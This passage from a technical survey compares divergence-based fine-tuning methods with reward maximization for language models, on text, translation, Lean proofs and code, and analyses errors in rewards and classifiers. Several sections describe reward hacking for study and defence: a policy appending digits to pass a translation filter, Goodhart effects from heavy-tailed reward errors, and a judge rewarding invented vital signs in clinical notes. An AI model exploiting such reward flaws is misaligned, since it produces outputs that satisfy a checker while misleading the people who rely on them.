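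Khalifa and colleagues write that the hybrid experiments increased each feature by just the right amount to reach the goals. Their own figures don't support this, least of all for scientists, where the share of women reached only 28.8%. The rarer a profession was at the start, the further its final share fell short of 100%. Still, most of these texts were about the requested profession, and the share of women rose to about four to five times its original level.

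### Translation, summaries and code

Korbak and colleagues extended the comparison to models with prompts, using the four filters on translations, summaries and Python functions. For translation and summarization, they trained T5-small, a small text-to-text model, on 5,000 inputs and tested it on another 5,000. For code, they trained GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3. The other methods in the comparison were REINFORCE and the KL-penalized method with an adaptive β. No method used reference answers during training.

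On a translation task that required number words to be translated as digits, DPG raised the share of outputs that met this requirement from 0.6% to about 70% and nearly halved the forward KL to the target. Translation quality, measured by overlap with reference translations (BLEU), fell only slightly, and a small drop was unavoidable because the references usually spell out numbers.

REINFORCE also met the constraint, but it added all the digits to the end of each translation, and its BLEU score collapsed. The filter checked only whether the digits were present, so these translations earned the full reward. The filtered target also permits such translations, but it gives them little probability because the base model rarely generates them.

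The KL-penalized policy stayed close to T5 and failed to improve satisfaction. A large β would explain this even if training worked perfectly. For a sentence with a pass rate of 0.6%, the optimal policy passes 1.6% of the time at β = 1 and 47% at β = 0.2. This setting of the penalty failed, but a smaller β might have worked.

A summary could pass the named-entity filter by listing names from the source, so Korbak and colleagues also compared each summary with a human-written one, counting shared entities and measuring overall word overlap (ROUGE). DPG increased the number of correct and relevant entities and improved the ROUGE score. The reward-maximizing methods reduced the variety and quality of the summaries. For code, DPG made more functions compile and reduced style violations, which had averaged four per function, without making the code less varied.

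These tasks are closer to practical uses than inserting a word into free text. The improvement in ROUGE is especially useful evidence because neither DPG nor the filter optimized that score.

### Ten tasks with a baseline

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 comparison after adding the noise-reducing baseline to DPG. Six of their ten tasks had pointwise constraints: the words "amazing" and "WikiLeaks", word lists for politics and science, and positive and negative sentiment. Two had distributional constraints. One required half of the biographies to be about women, and the other required a quarter to be about each of four topics. The last two tasks required half of the biographies to be about women and all of them to be about one topic, which was sports in one task and politics in the other.

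The comparison with reward maximization covers only the six pointwise tasks out of ten, because REINFORCE and PPO with a KL penalty could not run on the other four. The results resembled those from 2020. REINFORCE satisfied the constraints quickly but lost variety. The KL penalty limited how far the model moved from GPT-2, but the samples still became less varied and training was very unstable.

With the baseline, DPG moved closer to the target, stayed closer to GPT-2, and satisfied the constraints slightly more often. This improvement is easier to interpret than the gap between DPG and PPO. A policy can get closer to GPT-2 by satisfying the constraints less often, but that can't explain an improvement on all three measures.

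### The same target with different divergences

The earlier experiments changed the target, the divergence and the training algorithm at once. Go and colleagues changed only the divergence, using f-DPG, which can train towards the same target with forward KL, reverse KL (as in standard training with a KL penalty), total variation or Jensen–Shannon. They tested on 13 tasks and measured the distance to the target with all four divergences, so no version was judged only by the divergence it was trained on. They tuned the hyperparameters on the forward-KL version, which should have favoured that version.

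In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive, with β = 0.1. The target therefore multiplies the base model's probability by the classifier's probability raised to the tenth power. A text with a classifier score of 90% keeps 35% of its weight, and one with a score of 50% keeps 0.1%. In the word tasks, the model had to use "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks". The table shows averages for the two kinds of task.

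| Divergence | Sentiment: Self-BLEU-5 | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: satisfaction | Words: Self-BLEU-5 | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% | 0.66 | 90.6 |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 80.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% | 0.67 | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% | 0.66 | 79.5 |

On sentiment, Go and colleagues found that reverse KL gave the most positive and most predictable texts but the least varied ones, as its reputation suggests. It was by far the best method as measured by reverse KL, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences. The other methods reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

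On the word tasks, however, forward KL was the worst method even when Go and colleagues measured distance by forward KL, and the methods produced almost equally varied texts. They attribute forward KL's poor performance to noise from the large weights it gives rare samples. In a further test with the word "amazing", larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still trailed the other methods.

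A reward-tilted target gives some probability to texts without the word, so higher satisfaction isn't always better. The figures in the table appear to come from that target, since reverse KL can't work with a strict filter. If β was again 0.1, the word frequencies that Go and colleagues list imply that a perfect policy would average about 65% satisfaction. Jensen–Shannon reached 66% and forward KL only 45%. Khalifa and colleagues give a frequency for "Wikileaks" ten times as high, which would raise the estimate for a perfect policy to about 77%.

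No divergence was best on every task. For biographies of scientists, half of them women, all the alternatives beat forward KL. Reverse KL did best, though apparently with less variety. Total variation did poorly in the task that aimed to equalize how favourably GPT-2 wrote about Muslims and Christians. The base model was already fairly close to the target, and total variation's two-valued weights give a noisy signal at that range. On average, training closed only about 38% of the gap between the two groups. Jensen–Shannon also came closer to the target than forward KL for factual summaries and for code that compiles. In every comparison of constraint satisfaction and variety, no other method beat Jensen–Shannon on both.

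These results weaken the 2020 experiments' case against the KL penalty. With a fixed β and a shared training algorithm, Go and colleagues found that reverse KL lost some variety on sentiment, but they detected no loss on single words. Minimizing reverse KL therefore doesn't inevitably cause the near-total collapse that Khalifa and colleagues observed with PPO. But the two studies used different sentiment rewards and classifiers, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause of that collapse.

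Go and colleagues also tested a target that the network could match exactly. They started with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back towards the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture. Training with forward KL made the slowest progress, and the model moved away from the target as measured by total variation. With reverse KL, the model lost entropy at first but then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. When the network could match the target, the direction of the divergence thus affected the course of training more than the final result.

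Go and colleagues also repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Satisfaction improved with size, but the methods ranked in roughly the same order. They expect this pattern to continue in larger models, although their largest model was small even by the standards of 2023.

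## Comparisons on reasoning and theorem proving

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer exactly, by comparing it with a known result, running the code or verifying a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The filtered target suits this setting because the checker already supplies the yes/no filter.

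RLVR usually raises pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt. But with many attempts per problem, the base model often overtakes the trained one. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%. But the base model's average exceeds 50% with four attempts per problem and reaches 99.7% with 256, while the trained model's stays at 50%.

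A fall in pass@256 means that the model no longer solves some problems in 256 attempts. Researchers often describe this as a loss of diversity, but pass@k doesn't measure how varied the correct answers are. A model that always writes the same correct proof for a problem has a pass@k of 100% on that problem. Less varied attempts can still lower pass@256 on new problems, where the model's most common approach may not work.

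### Proving theorems in Lean

α-DPG ranges from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Kruszewski and colleagues tested it on writing proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies every step. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs, and held back 200 of about 10,000 solvable problems for testing. They trained with each method for 200 steps and sampled 512 proofs per step, with four proofs per problem for α-DPG and GRPO.

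The comparison included GRPO, both without a KL penalty and with a penalty of β = 0.1, and GPG, another policy gradient method. It also included two methods designed to preserve coverage: a version of GRPO that favours unlikely correct proofs, and pass@k training, which rewards a group of attempts if at least one is correct. Each trained model attempted every test problem 256 times. The last column of the table gives the variety of premises, which are the earlier results a proof relies on.

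| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO favouring unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
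| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.4% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 2.69 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Forward KL (α = 0) had the second-best coverage, after α = 0.25. Values of α near 1 matched reinforcement learning on pass@1. With few attempts, GRPO without a penalty was far ahead of the base model, but the base model overtook it at 16 attempts.

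The test set has 200 problems, so each one counts for half a percentage point of pass@256. The α = 0.25 model solved 177 problems, the base model 173 and GRPO 162. The lead of 15 problems over GRPO is large, but the lead of 4 over the base model could be chance. Even if the α = 0.25 model had solved every problem the base model did plus four more, a sign test would give p = 0.125. Two neighbouring settings also differ by more than four problems, with 172 solved at α = 0.96 and 163 at α = 0.97.

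Of the 13 values of α that Kruszewski and colleagues tried, 0.96 looks like the best compromise, since the model trained with it nearly equals GRPO's pass@1 and solves ten more problems. At 0.97, almost all of the extra coverage is gone. A fair test would choose α on problems not used in the comparison.

Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by how often a model solved them: easy (at least 80% of attempts), medium (20% to 80%) and hard (below 20%). GRPO and the α = 0.999 model made many medium and hard problems easy, but left others unsolved in all 256 attempts. The α = 0.25 model and GRPO with β = 0.1 made fewer problems easier, but only three became unsolvable.

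Premise entropy fell from 4.14 nats for the base model, equivalent to about 63 equally common premises per problem, to 2.60 nats for GRPO, equivalent to about 13. Models that used more varied premises tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. However, the counts appear to include failed proofs, so a model that fails more often could seem more varied without being able to produce more correct proofs.

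To see whether training had produced new kinds of proof, they sampled 16 solutions to one test problem from each model. The base model gave all of these solutions a high probability. All 16 samples from the GRPO-trained model were the same proof.

### Why α trades accuracy for coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula that splits the α-divergence into two parts. With ρ for the policy's accuracy and π⁺ for the policy restricted to correct answers,

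D_α(π, p) = (1 − ρ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + ρ^α·D_α(π⁺, p)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 0, the first term becomes −log ρ and the formula reduces to the forward-KL identity behind GUARD. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit for any accuracy below 100%, so it outweighs the second term.

In their example, the target assigns 50% probability to each of two correct answers. A broad policy assigns 33% to each and is wrong 34% of the time. A narrow policy assigns them 80% and 10% and is wrong 10% of the time.

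| α | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 1.33 |

The broad policy is closer to the target under forward KL, and the narrow one is closer from α = 0.5 upwards.

This ranking matters only for policies that don't match the target distribution, and the trained provers were far from matching it. Their average accuracy was 62%, so their average forward KL on the test problems was at least −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48 nats.

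It is unclear whether α changed the best policy the network can represent or only the path of training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the resulting policy keeps more coverage than one trained at a high α throughout, the path matters. They left this experiment to later work.

The α = 0 run also only approximated the forward-KL gradient, because estimating Z(x) from the same four proofs capped every weight p/π at 4. The separate limit of 10 on these weights should therefore never have taken effect, yet training at low α was unstable without it. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and one base model.

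The GRPO results cast doubt on their main conclusion, that diversity is lost because of the divergence rather than the target. Without a KL penalty, GRPO has no target that includes the base model's proportions, so comparing it with forward KL changes both the target and the divergence. GRPO with β = 0.1 does minimize reverse KL to such a target. For a problem that the base model solves 55% of the time, samples from this target are correct more than 99.9% of the time, so it is nearly the same as the filtered target. With these similar targets, forward and reverse KL gave nearly the same result. The GRPO run solved 174 problems with a pass@1 of 60.7%, and the forward KL run with α = 0 solved 176 with a pass@1 of 61.8%.

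### Rehearsing problems the model has mastered

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use forward KL to preserve old abilities while ordinary reinforcement learning adds new ones. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the base model answer each training question eight times. Questions with at least six correct answers (seven for the stronger Qwen models) count as mastered. The method then treats the two groups differently:

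- On questions that are not yet mastered, it maximizes the reward with no penalty for leaving the base model.
- On mastered questions, it ignores the reward and minimizes KL(a‖π), using an answer that the base model wrote before training.

Li and colleagues use "forward KL" to mean KL(a‖π), the divergence from the base model to the policy. Here it is nearly the same as forward KL to the filtered target. They keep a mastered question only if its stored answer is correct, so the stored answers are samples from the filtered target. At a pass rate of 75%, that target is only 0.29 nats from the base model. The forward-KL version is therefore effectively rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mastered questions combined with reinforcement learning on the rest.

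Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries and tested on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, and Spider, a similar benchmark outside the training data. The single attempt in the table uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
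| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Forward and reverse KL were practically tied on Bird. Forward KL did much better on Spider, although its pass@16 was still 7.5 points below the base model's. Its lead over reverse KL was larger on mathematics, which none of these models had been trained on. The average scores over six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, were 60.4% for the base model, 52.4% for GRPO, 48.5% for the reverse-KL penalty and 61.0% for forward KL.

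Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL sacrifices generalization by concentrating on the training data. That doesn't explain why the penalty did worse than no penalty, since a penalty for leaving the base model keeps the optimal policy closer to that model on the training questions.

The DPH-RL comparison also changes more than the direction of the divergence. DPH-RL removes the penalty on hard questions and trains on stored correct answers to easy ones, and no experiment applied reverse KL to the easy questions alone. Versions within the same framework that move from near reverse KL towards forward KL are a better test of the divergence. Pass@16 rose steadily along this range, from 69.1% to 71.6% on Bird and from 80.1% to 85.7% on Spider, while single-attempt accuracy hardly changed on Bird.

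However, raising only the weight of the Jensen–Shannon term from 0.01 to 0.2 had a similar effect, increasing pass@16 from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird and from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider. Different divergences can constrain the policy more or less strongly at the same weight, so the steady rise may partly reflect a stronger constraint to stay close to the base model.

The results also depend on which questions are used. When Li and colleagues applied both the Jensen–Shannon term and the reward to all 8,958 questions, pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, the highest of any trained model in this comparison. But single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. More rehearsal preserved more of the base model's coverage but left less room for improvement.

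The results in mathematics are less convincing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 70.4% over seven benchmarks with forward KL and 68.0% with a reverse-KL penalty, again with 8 to 64 attempts. The entire lead comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which contain only 30 problems each. The forward-KL model solved two more problems on the first and three more on the second, while the averages on the other five benchmarks were equal. With Llama, forward KL scored 54.4%, above GRPO's 51.8% but slightly below the base model's 55.1%.

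### Matching the rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* describes its method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), as an approximation of forward KL. (A separate method from 2025, for diffusion language models, is also called DMPO.) For a group of G sampled answers, it defines a target from the rewards and a second distribution from the policy:

p(i) = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

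q(i) = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

Here τ is a temperature and φᵢ is the average log-probability per token of answer i. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between p(i) and q(i) to the GRPO loss. It uses squared error rather than forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when q(i) is small.

Because this loss averages over tokens, it barely penalizes collapse. If two correct answers of 100 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6, the policy writes the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, since their total log-probabilities differ by 10 nats. But q gives them 52.5% and 47.5%, close to the target of 50% each, so the squared error is only 0.0006. The paper claims that at zero loss the policy samples answers in proportion to exp(r/τ). That doesn't follow, because only the averages per token have to match. Dividing by length changes the target,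 as it does in FlowRL.

Once the policy stops sampling an answer, that answer no longer enters any group, so this loss cannot bring it back. The paper also treats GRPO as the limit as the temperature goes to zero. The target then contains only the highest-reward answers, so it is narrow whichever divergence is used.

The experiments used hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, which have many valid solutions of different quality. The main measure was the quality ratio, which compares solutions with those of a near-optimal solver. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. The paper also reports gains of 2.0% in mathematics and 2.3% on tasks unlike the training data.

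These results show that the added loss helps a model find better solutions, possibly by improving exploration during training. They don't directly measure variety, and DMPO's group target doesn't involve the base model, so the results provide little evidence about preserving that model's mix of correct answers.

### Counting different solutions

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, separate variety from accuracy. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions in five areas: graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra, and choosing ingredients under constraints. The checker reports whether an answer is correct and which solution, or mode, it represents, so different wordings of one solution don't count as variety.

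If q_c is the share of correct answers that use mode c, their measure is

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two correct answers use different modes. It doesn't depend directly on accuracy, whereas the number of distinct correct answers does. The base model in the earlier example writes text A 4% of the time and text B 1%. Eight samples contain 0.36 distinct correct texts on average, and PCMD is 0.32. If training makes every answer correct but shifts the mix to 95% A and 5% B, eight samples contain 1.34 distinct correct texts on average, while PCMD falls to 0.095. The count rises even though the correct answers have become more alike.

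d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, an unbiased variant called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, using five seeds for each area. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, that number fell to as few as 22.

The most capable commercial models also concentrated their output on few answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems and answered correctly every time. However, it produced only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average, and 95.1% of pairs of correct answers matched. On Python problems with several hundred solutions on average, 512 attempts produced only one to four different solutions. Across the three difficulty levels tested, the seven commercial models answered 99.1% of questions correctly,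 with an average PCMD of 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% correctly.

Extra attempts find few new solutions once a model concentrates its probability on one solution. The results for commercial models do not show that reinforcement learning caused this concentration, because the experiments did not test the same models before that training. The Qwen experiments include this comparison.

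### Practising rare solutions

To counter the collapse, d'Aliberti and colleagues store solutions as the policy discovers them. The first time a correct mode appears for a training problem, the algorithm saves one example, e_c. It then adds this loss to ordinary training:

−(1/|B|)·Σ_{c∈B} log π(e_c|x)/|e_c|

where B is the set of stored modes for the problem and |e_c| is the example's length. They call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO.

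The reward and the main training objective stay the same, but the extra term is a supervised loss. Apart from its division by length, this loss minimizes forward KL to a target that gives every stored example equal probability. It also supplies examples of modes that the policy now rarely produces, which on-policy forward KL lacks. Unlike the filtered target, it gives common and rare solutions equal weight.

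With Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easiest level, Re:Max's pass@8 was 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, and its effective number of correct modes was 1.9 times as high. The effective number is 1/Σ_c q_c², which equals the actual number when all modes are equally common. The gains persisted on harder problems but were smaller in some areas. On second-level graph problems, replay raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 with MaxRL.

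Replay does not require more sampled answers, but it trains on up to 16 additional stored examples per problem, so some of the gain may come from extra updates. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed modes in proportion to how often the policy had found them, overall accuracy was about the same as with equal weights, but variety was lower. Repeating past successes therefore accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, and equal weighting accounts for part of the variety.

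The additional solutions can be useful. The researchers took eight answers to a problem and then removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. Models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one answer that was still valid.

Another way to keep the usual divergence is to reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds a numbered role to the prompt, such as "You are role 3", and rewards each sufficiently good answer for differing in meaning from the other roles' answers. It keeps GRPO's penalty for diverging from the base model. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. These prompts differed in their role numbers, and the diversity tests covered writing and brainstorming, so the result may not carry over to proofs.

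### Divergence, anchor or exploration

The Lean experiments provide the best evidence that the choice of divergence matters, because they changed only α and kept the model, the data and the filtered target the same. But lowering α also strengthens the pull towards the base model's mix of correct answers. This pull almost vanishes as α approaches 1.

Two results suggest that this anchor matters more than the direction of the KL. In Lean, GRPO with β = 0.1 kept almost as much coverage as forward KL, although it minimizes reverse KL. MaxRL has no fixed anchor, and it lost variety on ModeBench even though its limiting objective is forward KL to the policy's own correct answers. The two results come from different tasks and models, so the comparison is indirect. The Lean study also tried only β = 0 and β = 0.1. A more direct test would vary β in GRPO as finely as Kruszewski and colleagues varied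 α, tune both methods on separate problems, and compare coverage at equal pass@1.

An anchor can preserve only the variety that the base model already has. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with KL penalties of different strengths in the three areas where they could measure the initial variety. On average, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety led to lower accuracy. But the penalty did better on Python and ingredient problems, where the base model already used many solutions. Replay was limited by what the policy discovered during training.

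The best choice therefore depends on which useful solutions the base model already produces. If it produces many of them, matching the filtered target or using a moderate KL penalty can preserve them. If it strongly favours one solution, keeping its proportions preserves that bias too, so the method has to find the rarer solutions and train on them more often than the base model would produce them.

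## What happens when the reward or classifier is wrong

If the classifier that defines a target makes mistakes, a policy can match the target perfectly and still write bad outputs. Suppose that 1% of the base model's outputs are good, and that a classifier accepts all of them plus 1% of the rest. It is right about 99% of base-model outputs, which sounds reliable. Its acceptance rate is

Z = 0.01 + 0.99·0.01 = 0.0199

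so good outputs make up 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%, of the filtered target. Rarer good outputs make this worse. If only 0.1% of base outputs were good, the same classifier would give a target with 9% good outputs. For a target with 90% good outputs in the original example, the classifier could accept only about 0.11% of the bad ones.

The filtered target limits how probable any single false positive can become. It keeps false positives in the same proportions to one another as in the base model, and it multiplies no output's probability by more than 1/Z, which is about 50 here. A bad text that the base model writes once in a million samples can therefore appear at most about once in 20,000. Reward maximization without a KL penalty has no such limit and may collapse onto one false positive, much as REINFORCE learned to add all the digits at the end of its translations.

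If half of the target's outputs are good, and a collapsed policy is equally likely to settle on a good output or a bad one, both have an average accuracy of 50% over many training runs. Eight samples from the target include at least one good output 99.6% of the time, but the collapsed policy returns the same text eight times. The target's variety helps only users who can recognize a good output more reliably than the classifier can.

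### Errors in a graded reward

In a reward-tilted target, an error of e in one output's reward multiplies that output's odds by exp(e/β), so a large enough error can make almost any output likely, however rare it was. In the earlier example, 5% of answers are correct, each correct answer gets a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates a nonsense text by enough, that text can become likely under the target even though the base model writes it only once in a million samples.

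| Reward of the nonsense text | Its share of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

Capping all rewards at 1 would reduce the last two shares to the first.

A filter has the same effect as a cap, because a text that passes gains nothing from a higher score. If the filter accepts scores above 0.9, two texts with scores of 0.91 and 0.99 keep their relative probabilities. Tilting by the score with β = 0.01 would multiply the second text's probability relative to the first by about 3,000. Training on the score without a KL penalty favours higher scores for as long as the policy can find them.

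A KL penalty gives training an end point. So does a constraint on the average reward, because it doesn't push the reward any higher once the average reaches the required value. But a few badly overrated texts can account for much of that average, so meeting the constraint guarantees only that the measured reward averages the required value.

### When rare errors dominate

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true quality V and an error X, and studied when a KL penalty protects against the error. Whether it does depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

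If a reward's errors have a heavy tail and quality doesn't, a policy can reach any average reward while staying close to the base model, with quality still at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model. Raising the share of outputs with rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 1.5 and puts the policy only 0.013 nats from the base model. Raising the share with rewards above a million to one in a million gives the same increase at a distance of 0.00003 nats.

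With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β, so the reward-tilted target doesn't exist. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, which makes Z finite, but the outputs with the largest reward errors can still get most of the target's probability.

Errors with light tails are much less harmful if they are independent of quality. The factor exp((V + X)/β) is a product of one term for quality and one for error, so with independent errors, tilting improves quality exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward. If quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, tilting at β = 0.5 raises each by 2 on average. Half of the measured gain is error, and the target is 4 nats from the base model, compared with 2 for a perfect reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can grow without limit as β goes to 0 if errors are independent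 of quality, both have light tails and quality itself has no upper limit.

They prove similar results for accepting only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, which gives a filtered target. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the base model's. For example, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and one output in 10,000 mistakenly gets an enormous score, regardless of its quality.

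| Share of base outputs accepted | Mistakes in the target | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 1.98 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Making the filter stricter helps at first, but tightening it further undoes all the improvement. The increase stays within the limit of 1/Z in every row, but in the last row that limit is 10,000-fold.

Kwa and colleagues concede that errors seem to depend on quality in practice. In their counterexample, only mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality, have errors. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every level of quality, and they vary more than quality does. A high score threshold then selects mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so average quality stops improving as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because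 the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, but the distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is evidence against heavy tails in these two models' scores, although no search can cover all strings. Other researchers have found that optimizing a reward model too far lowers true quality, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between the reward model's error and true quality.

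### Covering the target's mistakes

A mass-covering policy keeps a target's faulty regions along with its good ones. Suppose half of the target is good answers that all use one method, and the other half is wrong answers that all use one trick. A policy that covers both halves is wrong half of the time, while a mode-seeking policy that keeps only one is either always right or always wrong. The classifier can't guide the mode-seeking policy towards the good answers because it accepts both kinds.

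The outcome may depend on how the mistakes are distributed. If good answers form one large group and false positives are scattered over many small ones, a mode-seeking policy is more likely to keep the good group. If one simple trick produces false positives on most prompts, the policy may learn the trick instead.

Forward KL can also add mistakes that are not in the target, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. Running the classifier again on finished outputs removes the ones it rejects but not its false positives, which it accepts again.

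### Choosing which outputs to check

In the opening example, the classifier judges 99% of base-model outputs correctly, but only half of the outputs it accepts. Checking it on base-model samples therefore gives little warning of what training will produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) studies which outputs experts should label when they can label only a few.

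Let h be the true reward, j an automated judge, and r the judge after experts' labels have helped to correct it. The theory assumes that training against any reward f reaches the exact reward-tilted target p_f. The penalized true reward, J, is then highest for p_h, and training on r instead loses β·KL(p_r‖p_h). If the labelled outputs come from a distribution ρ, the loss has the bound

J(p_h) − J(p_r) ≤ (C/(2β))·Var_ρ(h − r)

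The variance measures the errors that remain after correction. C is the largest value of p(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all targets p tilted by r, h, or a weighted average of the two. The bound is weak when a trained model would often write outputs that the labels rarely cover.

Since h is unknown, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider all rewards within a chosen distance of the judge. For each output, they find the highest probability under any of the corresponding targets, then normalize these values to get a distribution called the envelope. Drawing labels from the envelope minimizes the worst possible C. The guarantee requires both h and r to lie within the chosen distance, and they admit that one usually can't verify this.

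The distance has two limits, one on the standard deviation of the difference from the judge and one, S, on its range. When S is the limit that matters, an output with probability s under the judge's own target has the unnormalized weight

s / (s + (1 − s)·exp(−S/β))

If that target assigns two answers probabilities of 99% and 1%, and S/β = 5, the envelope assigns the rarer answer 37.5%. To sample from the envelope, one can train a model against the judge and then accept or reject its outputs according to their probabilities. In some simulations, this would have taken hundreds of thousands of draws per accepted output. One can instead train with an added bonus for rare outputs, but Dandapanthula and colleagues demonstrated this only on small sets of outputs.

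They also prove a result for a model with one good output and K equally rare bad ones that the judge overrates, where each label corrects only the output it is attached to. With K = 100 and a combined base probability of 1% for the bad outputs, about 1,540 labels on samples from the envelope are enough to find all the bad outputs with 95% probability, if β is small enough. Sampling from the base model would take about 52,000 labels on average. No other method of drawing independent samples can improve on the envelope by more than a constant factor.

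In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a larger Qwen model judged their completeness. The judge gave credit for recording vital signs, even invented ones. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure, a heart rate and other figures, and the judge gave it full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the expert. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and DPO then trained Qwen3-4B on the revised scores. The table shows results after 128 updates, averaged over three seeds.

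| Source of the labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage but hardly improved on the untrained model. The comparison is also a weak test of the envelope's exact formula. The sampler accepted about 80% of the notes from the model trained against the judge, so the envelope's total variation distance from that model could be at most about 0.2. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labelling that model's outputs directly also worked in this task. The envelope did better in simulations where the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts.

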